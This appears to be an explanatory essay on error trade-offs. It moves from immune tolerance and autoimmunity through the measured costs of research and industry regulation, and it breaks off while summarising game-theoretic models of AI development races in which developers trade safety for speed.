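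Measurements are close to this optimum, with between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million untrained killer T cells recognising a typical viral fragment. Evolution may not fully explain this, since negative selection also removes the broadest receptors. De Boer and colleagues conclude that both processes contribute.

### Learning tolerance from a small sample

This calculation assumes that the thymus tests each T cell against every fragment, but it probably does not have time. Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, cite an estimate that a developing T cell encounters about 7,000 of the body's fragments, or 2–10% of those it would need to check. They also argue that T cells cannot compensate by learning a rule, because no rule reliably separates the body's own fragments from foreign ones.

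Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) propose in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling* that a small sample can still be enough. They modelled about 426,000 human protein fragments that one common MHC type can display, and estimated that each T cell encounters between 20,000 and 200,000 of them in the thymus. Two conditions allow tolerance to extend to the rest.

First, fragments that are common in other tissues also tend to be common in the thymus, with a correlation of 0.76, and only 0.6% are missing from it entirely. A T cell is therefore likely to encounter its most dangerous targets during testing.

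Second, each receptor binds many similar fragments. A receptor that best fits one human fragment also binds 44 other human fragments on average, compared with 12 if human fragments were scattered at random. The T cell dies if it meets any of these fragments, so it can be eliminated without meeting the one it fits best.

Meyer and colleagues calculate a cell's chance of survival as (1 − T)^k, where T is the share of fragments displayed in the thymus that its receptor binds and k is the number of fragments it samples. A cell that binds 1 in 100,000 of the displayed fragments has a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 samples, while one that binds 1 in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.005%. The cells that survive mostly recognise rare fragments and can do relatively little damage.

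In the model, sampling 5% of the fragments reduced self-reactivity in the body by more than 80%, and sampling 23% reduced it by more than 95%. Protection almost disappeared when each receptor could bind only its best match.

Meyer and colleagues tested their simulated thymus against a rare disease. People with mutations in the gene *AIRE* display fewer of the body's proteins in the thymus and develop autoimmunity in several organs. When the researchers removed the protein fragments that depend on *AIRE* from the simulation, the T cells that became more likely to survive could bind 19 of the 21 proteins that an earlier survey had confidently identified as targets in these patients.

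The model is consistent with the finding that self and foreign fragments look alike, because it extends tolerance from one fragment to its close neighbours and needs no general rule to tell them apart. But some of those neighbours are foreign, so the same process must remove some useful receptors. Meyer and colleagues found that negative selection left the number of receptors for random fragments almost unchanged. Viral fragments are closer to human ones than random fragments are, so this result probably understates the loss. The model also relies mainly on gene activity to infer which fragments cells display, and its rule for what a receptor can bind comes from experiments on only 25 fragments.

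### How better information reduces both errors

Moving a threshold trades one error for the other, whereas better information reduces the overlap between the two distributions. Suppose the defence in the original example averages four independent readings of each target. The averages stay at 0 and 2, but the standard deviation halves to 0.5. With the threshold at 1, sensitivity rises from 84% to 98%, and false positives fall from 16% to 2.3%. About 30% of alarms are real, compared with 5% before. If misses become ten times as harmful, the best threshold produces false positives in 7.7% of harmless cases instead of 56%.

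T cells seem to combine their readings in a similar way. Mora and Walczak describe a theory in which an immune response starts only when enough T cells recognise the same fragment. Because the thymus has removed some of the self-reactive cells, 10 to 30 T cells might recognise one of the body's own fragments, while 50 to 100 might recognise a foreign one. The best minimum for starting a response would then be about 40. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* cites experiments that put the minimum at about 30. In its own analysis, one receptor was not enough to identify reliably which group of T cells it came from, but a few dozen receptors from the same group were.

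Combining readings helps much less if they share the same errors, so a second kind of evidence can be more useful than another reading of the first. T cells, for example, generally respond more strongly when the surrounding tissue is also inflamed. The comment in The Evolution and Medicine Review compares such two-signal systems to a radiation counter that registers a flash only when two photocells fire together. If each photocell misfires at random in 1% of intervals, both misfire in only 0.01%. The counter misses real flashes that only one photocell detects, but more sensitive photocells can compensate and still produce fewer false alarms than a single photocell would.

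Mora and Walczak point out that the initial number of T cells that recognise a fragment can vary 10-fold or even 100-fold. If 200 T cells recognise one of the body's own fragments and the thymus removes half, the remaining 100 are as numerous as the T cells for a foreign fragment that began with 100. Requiring a quorum of T cells therefore cannot prevent autoimmunity without further controls, such as regulatory T cells.

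## Measured costs of autoimmunity and the mechanisms that restrain it

Between 2000 and 2019, 19 common autoimmune diseases affected 10.2% of the UK population (13.1% of women and 7.4% of men). *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time and by age* (Conrad, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures from the health records of 22 million people. Most of these diseases have no cure and need lifelong treatment.

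Estimates from other countries are lower, partly because researchers define autoimmune disease differently. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* used German insurance claims for 31 diseases and found a prevalence of 8.6%. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* found a prevalence of about 4.6% across 105 diseases, but required evidence that self-reactive T cells or antibodies contribute to each one. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 19 diseases may not meet this stricter definition.

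Some of this harm may have little to do with how sensitive the immune system is. In the UK data, new diagnoses were 14% more common in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived, and doctors diagnosed type 1 diabetes more often in winter. These patterns suggest that environmental causes contribute, and removing them would not necessarily weaken immune defences.

Prevalence therefore does not show how much autoimmunity results from a trade-off with protection. In such a trade-off, a change that reduces self-attack also lets more threats through, as raising a detection threshold does. But a broken component can increase self-attack without improving protection.

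### Releasing the brakes on T cells

T cells carry proteins that restrain their activity, including CTLA-4 and PD-1. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block these proteins so that T cells attack tumours more strongly. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, and nivolumab blocks PD-1.

The CheckMate 067 trial randomly assigned 945 people with advanced melanoma to one of these drugs or both. Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues (2024), in *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma*, followed them for at least ten years. *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients* gives the rates of severe side effects:

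| Treatment | Alive at 10 years | Median survival | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs | 43% | 71.9 months | 59.1% |
| Nivolumab | 37% | 36.9 months | 22.4% |
| Ipilimumab | 19% | 19.9 months | 27.7% |

Before ipilimumab became available in 2011, median survival with advanced melanoma was less than a year. Many of the side effects are immune attacks on healthy organs such as the bowel and liver, but the figures include every severe effect that doctors attributed to treatment, whether or not it was an immune attack.

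For every 100 patients, about 37 more had severe side effects on ipilimumab plus nivolumab than on nivolumab alone, and six more were alive after ten years. The extra harm is clearer than the extra benefit, because the trial was not designed to compare these two groups and the difference in survival could be due to chance.

Nivolumab alone, however, saved more lives than ipilimumab alone and caused less harm. The results of treatment evidently depend on which inhibitory pathway a drug blocks, as well as on how strongly it activates T cells. If only the strength of the immune response mattered, the drug that saved more lives should also have caused more harm.

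Doctors can also treat the autoimmune side effects without obviously losing the benefit. Among patients who took both drugs and survived the first six months, 59% of those given immune-modulating medication in that period had not died of melanoma by year ten, compared with 56% of the others. This is weak evidence because patients were not randomly assigned to the medication. Those with the strongest immune responses may have been more likely both to need it and to control their tumours.

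### Blocking TNF

Doctors treat rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and psoriasis with drugs that block tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that promotes inflammation. TNF also helps the body contain the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, so blocking it can reactivate an infection that has been dormant for years. *Toward a monogenic architecture of human infections* lists inherited TNF deficiency among the rare genetic causes of tuberculosis, which supports the idea that TNF helps contain the bacteria.

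This is a true trade-off, because the drugs reduce both inflammation and protection by blocking the same protein, but its size depends on which protein they block. Cardona (2026), in *Rethinking TYK2 P1104A*, describes a large comparison of drugs that block TNF with drugs that block the immune messengers IL-17, IL-23 or IL-12. After statistical adjustment, the risk of tuberculosis was about 1.9 to 2.6 times as high with TNF blockers. The comparison relied on unvalidated diagnostic codes, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

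### A gene variant with opposite effects

Inside cells, the enzyme TYK2 relays signals from several immune messengers. A variant called P1104A weakens it. *Deep mutational scanning reveals pharmacologically relevant insights into TYK2 signaling and disease* confirmed in data on more than a million people that the variant protects against many autoimmune diseases.

People with two copies also seem to be much more vulnerable to tuberculosis. *Impaired IL-23–dependent induction of IFN-γ underlies mycobacterial disease* reports that their odds of the disease were about 90 times those of other people in studies from places outside Europe where tuberculosis is common. About 1 in 600 people of European descent has two copies, but among Britons in a large research database, they account for about 1% of tuberculosis cases since the Second World War, roughly six times their share of the population.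 The proposed mechanism is a weaker response to IL-23, which normally prompts immune cells to release interferon gamma, a signal that helps other cells kill the bacteria inside them.

Ancient DNA suggests that this vulnerability once mattered a great deal. *Human ancient DNA analyses reveal the high burden of tuberculosis in Europeans* examined 1,013 ancient genomes and estimated that, from about 2,000 years ago, having two copies of the variant reduced reproductive success by 20%. A larger study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), found that selection changed direction, with the variant rising from almost nothing to about 9% of gene copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then falling to about 3%. The best compromise apparently changed as different diseases became common.

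Cardona disputes the trade-off. Drugs that block IL-23 have caused few cases of tuberculosis, and the variant also weakens type I interferon signals, which can themselves make tuberculosis worse. In one British dataset, the 249 people with two copies of the variant were no more likely than others to go to hospital with such infections.

That last comparison has little statistical power. If a country has 3 new cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people each year, 249 people with normal susceptibility would have one case about every 134 years. With six times the risk, they would have one about every 22 years. The drug evidence is more relevant, but Cardona accepts that blocking a messenger for part of adulthood may differ from a lifelong genetic effect.

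A second gene in the same pathway supports the trade-off. In *Humans homozygous for rare or common hypomorphic IL23R variants*, Olguín Calderón, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that people with two copies of any of four variants that weaken the IL-23 receptor were unusually common among the tuberculosis patients they studied. One of these variants, R381Q, makes up as much as 10% of gene copies in some populations and also protects against Crohn's disease. Two genes that affect the same signal therefore show the same combination of benefit and harm, which would be a surprising coincidence if the link with tuberculosis were false.

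### Did plague favour variants that cause autoimmunity?

In 2022, Jennifer Klunk and colleagues proposed that the Black Death had left Europeans with variants that now promote autoimmune disease. They analysed DNA from 206 people buried in London and Denmark before, during or after the epidemic, and reported that variants near immune genes had changed in frequency more than those in neutral DNA. Their main example was a variant near *ERAP2*, which encodes an enzyme that trims protein fragments before MHC molecules display them to T cells. The variant seemed to have helped people survive plague, and it raises the risk of Crohn's disease today.

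The estimated advantage was several times larger than for any other common human variant. Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*, raised four objections:

- When they randomly shuffled which Londoners had died before and after the plague, 7% of the shuffles gave an even stronger result for immune genes than the real data did.
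- The original study had calculated variant frequencies incorrectly. After correction, none of its four highlighted variants met its own criteria.
- Those criteria were so lenient that chance alone would produce a qualifying variant about half the time.
- The *ERAP2* variant made up 46.6% of gene copies in English remains between 1,000 and 2,000 years old and 43.8% in people of British or Irish ancestry today, a difference that chance can explain.

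Vilgalys, Klunk and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Barton et al*, corrected the frequencies and still found *ERAP2* to be the strongest candidate, with a p-value of 0.000012. They argue that a brief advantage during the plague need not change the variant's frequency permanently, because its costs would push the frequency back down. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which immune cells with the variant controlled plague bacteria better. But they accept that their estimate of the variant's advantage may be too high.

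The laboratory result shows the variant could have helped during the plague. The evidence on whether it spread because of the plague comes from ancient DNA, and the samples are small. In a separate group of 50 people from Cambridgeshire, the variant's frequency rose from 52% to 60%, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* found no change in the diversity of the genes that encode MHC molecules. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Another look at selection and the Black Death*, values the laboratory evidence but calls for larger samples from more places.

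There is better evidence that selection has favoured some autoimmune risk variants over longer periods. Akbari and colleagues analysed 15,836 ancient genomes and found that one variant rose from almost zero to about 20% of gene copies in the past 4,000 years. People with two copies of it are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers an immune attack on the intestine. A variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis rose from almost zero to about 16% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, then declined.

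Infections are a plausible cause of these increases, but the genomes do not show which infections. Selection did not favour every risk variant. One associated with rheumatoid arthritis became less common, and the study found no evidence of sustained selection on the *IL23R* variant that protects against Crohn's disease. These findings are consistent with a trade-off, but they show one only if the variants that spread also protected people against some other disease.

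### Regulatory T cells

Because many self-reactive T cells survive the thymus, the immune system needs further controls. Mora and Walczak cite studies that found many of these cells in the blood and tissues of healthy people. Groups of T cells are also hard to tell apart by a single receptor, which suggests that the thymus doesn't remove all the self-reactive ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers read the two halves of each receptor separately.

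Regulatory T cells suppress many of the self-reactive T cells that survive selection in the thymus. In the 1990s, Shimon Sakaguchi showed that mice given T cells without regulatory T cells developed autoimmune disease, and that adding the regulatory cells prevented it. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell later traced a fatal immune disease in mice to a gene now called *Foxp3*, which regulatory T cells need to develop and function. The three shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

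Children with severe mutations in the human gene *FOXP3* have no working regulatory T cells. Nearly all are boys, because the gene is on the X chromosome. They often develop severe diarrhoea, eczema and type 1 diabetes within months of birth, and most die in early childhood without treatment. A transplant of blood stem cells can save them by supplying working regulatory T cells.

This disease, called IPEX, shows that removing some self-reactive cells in the thymus is not enough to keep a person alive. But it results from a fault in one component and provides little evidence about trade-offs. The children are not better protected from infection, and many have serious infections. People with mutations in *AIRE*, who display too few of the body's proteins in the thymus, have a similar problem. Many also get persistent yeast infections because their antibodies block immune messengers needed to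 control yeast. In both diseases, repairing the fault can reduce self-attack without weakening defence.

### Second signals and collective decisions

A T cell usually needs two signals to launch a full response. The first comes from the fragment its receptor binds. The second comes from other molecules on the cell displaying the fragment, and these molecules become more abundant when that cell detects infection or damage. A T cell that receives only the first signal can enter a state called anergy, in which it has difficulty multiplying. Self-reactive T cells are therefore likely to become anergic when they meet their target in healthy tissue.

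This requirement fails to protect healthy tissue when an infection provides the second signal nearby. It also helps explain the harm from ipilimumab, which blocks CTLA-4. CTLA-4 competes for the molecules that deliver the second signal, so blocking it makes that signal easier for T cells to get, whether they recognise a tumour or a healthy organ.

The number of active T cells needed for a response depends partly on a signaling molecule called IL-2. Active T cells release IL-2, which stimulates others to multiply, while regulatory T cells consume it. A few active cells may not produce IL-2 faster than it is consumed, but a larger group can. In experiments with mouse cells, the number of active cells affected whether T cells multiplied, died or became memory cells.

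Mora and Walczak compare this to the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each cell responds correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 41 cells is correct about 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But many cells might make the same mistake if the thymus displays too little of a particular protein.

### A theory of tolerance that combines these controls

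No single control explains the numbers, so Mora and Walczak propose a theory that combines partial removal in the thymus, collective responses and adaptation. In their account, a target activates T cells quickly and suppression more slowly, so the immune system responds mainly to changes in stimulation. Suppression has time to match the response if one of the body's own proteins steadily stimulates 100 T cells, but if a virus raises the number of stimulated cells from 10 to 100 within days, the response can grow before suppression catches up.

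Self-reactive T cells would then be tolerable as long as their targets stayed at a steady level. The theory predicts autoimmunity when the body suddenly makes much more of one of its proteins, or when a microbe carries a similar protein. A system that adapts to steady signals might also tolerate a slow-growing tumour, which would be a drawback of this kind of restraint.

Persistent infections are a problem for the theory. Cytomegalovirus, which stays in the body for life, provides fairly steady stimulation, yet a large and growing share of T cells responds to it. Mora and Walczak suggest that suppression may hold the response at a high level without shutting it off, but nobody has tested this idea quantitatively. It is also unclear whether there are enough regulatory T cells to hold it there, since they make up only about 5–10% of their class of T cells.

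## What strict control has cost in research and regulated industries

Unlike patients harmed by autoimmunity, the discoveries that scientists would have made under a looser rule cannot be counted. Economists instead estimate the loss by comparing people or firms that a rule restrained with similar ones that it did not. The quality of that comparison varies greatly from rule to rule.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

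In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No US law prohibited him from having them. Congress closed the gap in 1996, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving anything on a list of "select agents". After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, two stricter laws regulated possession as well as transfer and required background checks on everyone with access. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts this history, and Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules.

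Dias and colleagues (2010) estimated the cost by counting research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. Their comparison organism was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. The last column below shows what would have happened if output per dollar had fallen only as much as it did for *Klebsiella*:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Expected from the *Klebsiella* trend |
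|---|---|---|---|
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 17 |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that the price of research had risen about fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Adjusting for the *Klebsiella* trend reduces these increases to about 3.7-fold and 1.5-fold.

Some of the money clearly went to compliance. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, scientists describe paying for guards, cameras and walls, and recording the exact volume of a sample each time they moved it between containers. In 1998, an army virologist got clearance for a maximum-security laboratory in about a month. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained.

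But other things changed besides the laws. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research involved, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies under high containment. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that government agencies also added stricter programmes. Funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase probably produces fewer papers per dollar under any rules. As far as the figures show, *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so it is an imperfect comparison.

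Scientists published more papers on both organisms, and more institutions took part. New researchers joined the field, although many did not stay. The laws may have made each paper more expensive, but Congress was funding many more of them.

### Limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. The restriction reflected objections to destroying embryos, not safety concerns. Scientists could still use private or state money for newer lines, though anyone who also had federal money had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

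In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 key stem cell papers from before the policy. They did the same for 51 key papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and few laboratories could switch between them. Furman and colleagues then asked whether American work had fallen further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference.

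Suppose that before the policy, American and foreign scientists each published 100 follow-on papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. Afterwards, each group publishes 300 a year on RNA interference, and foreign scientists publish 200 on stem cells. We would then expect American scientists to publish 200 on stem cells too. If they publish only 82, the shortfall is 59%, which is what Furman and colleagues estimated for 2002 and 2003.

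The shortfall shrank to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable in 2007. Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard's stem cell institute, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001. The restriction therefore did the least harm where scientists had rich donors or colleagues abroad.

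Uncertainty about funding may have done as much damage as the rule. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, and a policy announced that August came too late to explain most of the shortfall. Since the 2000 election, scientists had not known whether the new administration would fund the work at all.

Here too, the result depends on the comparison group. The American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003 when measured against other kinds of stem cell research. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could move between the two fields. The lack of a clear shortfall in other years could mean that the policy discouraged neighbouring work, or that something else was holding back all American stem cell research.

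### Labour rules that begin at 50 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees that invents something and grows will have to pay for these, whereas a company with 20 can grow for some time before it does.

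Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of French firms that innovate dips just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so the paper also includes a better test, which compares how firms of different sizes responded when demand grew in foreign markets to which they already exported. Such growth generally led to more patents, but the response was much weaker in firms just below the threshold.

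They then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. In the model, the rules were equivalent to a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms innovating less, because they too keep less of the gain from growing. The total is less certain than the dip at the threshold because every large French firm is subject to the rules, so what these firms would have done without them can only be estimated with the model.

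The lost patents were all for incremental inventions. Aghion and colleagues explain that a firm about to cross the threshold has reason to try for an invention big enough to carry it well past. This finding is encouraging for anyone who worries that regulation prevents breakthroughs, but it may not hold elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Griffith and Macartney of multinational companies in countries with different levels of job protection, which found that stronger protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation.

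### Privacy law and mobile apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gave users more control over their personal data and allowed regulators to fine violators up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

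The fall in new apps matters more than the exits, because most apps that disappeared had few users. If developers could predict success, the law would deter only apps that would have failed. To test whether they could, Janßen and colleagues counted the new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year. These fell nearly as much as new apps overall, so the missing apps would probably have included about the usual share of successes. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

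This study has the weakest comparison of the four. GDPR covers any company anywhere that handles the data of people in the EU, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that, without a control group, the study probably overestimates the number of exits, and that other changes may better explain the decline.

This objection is weaker for new apps, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. A change in Google's policies could not easily have caused that, although a maturing market could have. The evidence on exits comes only from Google's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey confirms that the law had some effect, but these proportions are hard to reconcile with the loss of a third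 of all apps, even allowing for developers who had already quit and so could not answer.

### The two errors of a drug regulator

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. If we think of the regulator as a defence against bad drugs, rejecting a good one is a false positive.

The regulator chooses between these errors when it decides how strong the evidence from a trial must be. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. As with an immune response, the best standard depends on how much harm each error does and how often it could occur. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and trials are large enough that a drug that works has an 80% chance of passing at the usual standard. The best standards are then:

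| Relative harm of the two errors | Ineffective drugs that pass | Effective drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a good drug is 10 times worse | 28% | 99% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 92% |
| Approving a bad drug is 4.8 times worse | 2.5% | 80% |
| Approving a bad drug is 10 times worse | 1.3% | 72% |

In this example, the usual standard is right only if approving a bad drug does about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That ratio is plausible for a mild illness with several existing treatments, but not for a disease that will soon kill the patient anyway.

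*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used data on the burden of disease in the United States to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and calculated the best approval standard for individual diseases. In the 2015 version, the best standard for pancreatic cancer let 27.9% of ineffective drugs pass, about eleven times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual standard was too lax. A single standard for all diseases is therefore too strict for some and too lax for others, and loosening or tightening it for every disease would make some of these mistakes worse.

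The best standard depends heavily on the quality of the candidate drugs. If only one in ten works, the best standard in the first row of the table falls from 28% to about 9%. A more lenient regulator might also attract weaker candidates, so the best standard could change once companies responded.

Regulators may not choose the best standard even if they know it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reason to be too strict, because newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die waiting for a good one, the "invisible graveyard". I think this is right about the incentive, but its account of the costs is incomplete because nobody can identify the people a rejection saved either. The FDA is also more flexible than a fixed 2.5% standard suggests. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it can accept a higher risk of failure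 in drugs for seriously ill patients with no other options left.

### Benefits that the studies leave out

The four studies of regulation measure lost papers, patents and apps without subtracting the harm the rules prevented. Janßen and colleagues say policymakers should weigh their estimate against the value of privacy. They found that apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. In a summary of the French study, Aghion and colleagues write that the labour rules could still be worth having if people value job security highly enough.

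Strict control sometimes has a clear benefit. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In countries that had allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A study that counted only approvals would have recorded her decision as a loss.

A rule's benefit is much harder to measure when it guards against something rare. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010 and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But the chance of seven years without a theft is 93% if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 and 99% if it is 1 in 1,000, so the record barely helps distinguish the two. The difference could still decide whether the rules are worth their cost. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage, lowering the yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000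 is worth $900 million a year.

Scientists who work under the pathogen rules mostly support having them. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% agreed that the listed agents need regulation. Some critics want more regulation. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, called the required review of certain risky experiments "the one small bright spot" in otherwise almost unregulated research.

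Control can also increase innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite two studies, one of US states and one of four countries, in which stronger protection against dismissal led to more innovation. This may be because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards. But another study of the same changes in US law found that productivity and employment fell.

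The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars but left the method to the carmakers' engineers. Carmakers did not then know how to make such cuts cheaply, yet most American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

### Asilomar and rules that loosen

Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with strict rules and later relaxed them. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment.

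The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. Some work also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

Later evidence was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly, and when researchers gave such bacteria the DNA of a mouse virus, they were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

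The strict early guidelines hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard travelled to a high-containment laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope research centre instead built the gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines treated more leniently, and were the first to make human insulin in bacteria. How much the guidelines slowed the field as a whole is unknown, because other leading countries adopted similar ones at about the same time, leaving no good comparison.

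Asilomar is one case, and a fortunate one, because the feared danger turned out to be small. The restrictions were also unusually easy to relax. Research continued under containment, so it could produce evidence about the danger, and the agency that wrote the guidelines could revise them without a new law.

The pathogen list has been harder to shorten. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, call it a "regulatory one-way street". The list grew from 46 agents and toxins to 79 by 2008. A 2010 presidential order led to a shorter list of 66, with the strictest requirements reserved for the 13 most dangerous. Since then officials have changed that top tier only twice, both times by adding to it, and they have published no criteria for removing an agent. Wells and colleagues add that much of the evidence about these organisms is old or accumulates slowly, partly because the rules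 discourage people from studying them. An agent can therefore stay on the list because the research that might have justified removing it is missing.

### Features that make a rule expensive

Nobody has compared enough rules to measure which features matter most, but these cases suggest several that matter. A rule is likely to do more damage when it stops projects before anyone can tell which will succeed, as GDPR apparently did with new apps, because it removes future successes along with failures, much as a bottleneck removes useful mutations before they are tested. A rule that acts later, once a product has many users or has shown signs of danger, preserves more of this variety but allows some harm to occur first.

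Large fixed costs are another warning sign. A background check or a data protection officer costs much the same whether the work is risky or safe, and a small organisation has less income to pay for it. It helps to match the requirements to the danger, which the tiers of the pathogen list and the containment levels after Asilomar were meant to do. But if requirements rise sharply at a certain size, firms may avoid growing past it.

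The stem cell restriction's harm to research faded as scientists found other money and foreign partners. It would probably have lasted longer if the rule had covered private funding too. But the same alternatives would defeat the purpose of a safety rule, because a ban on a dangerous experiment achieves little if the experiment moves to another country.

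## Models of an AI race in which safety rules help or harm

Theorists model AI races as games in which developers choose between speed and safety, because there is no record of such races for economists to study, as there was for stem cell funding and French labour law. These games show when the choice that is best for each developer individually leaves all of them worse off, and when a rule against that choice would do more harm than good.

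### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus q, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

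Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers q by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth qe, so the expected gain is εqe/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at q = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, they choose complete safety.

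The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

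Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

In this model, a race is never more dangerous when teams are ignorant of their own and their rivals' capabilities than when they know them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

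Forcing every team to take full precautions could do no harm in this model, because nobody loses anything when the race is slow. Over-regulation is possible only in a model where speed has some value.

### When speed is worth having

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that rewards speed, in which two developers each try to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and takes precautions at a cost c. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. The developers share a small benefit b each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p.

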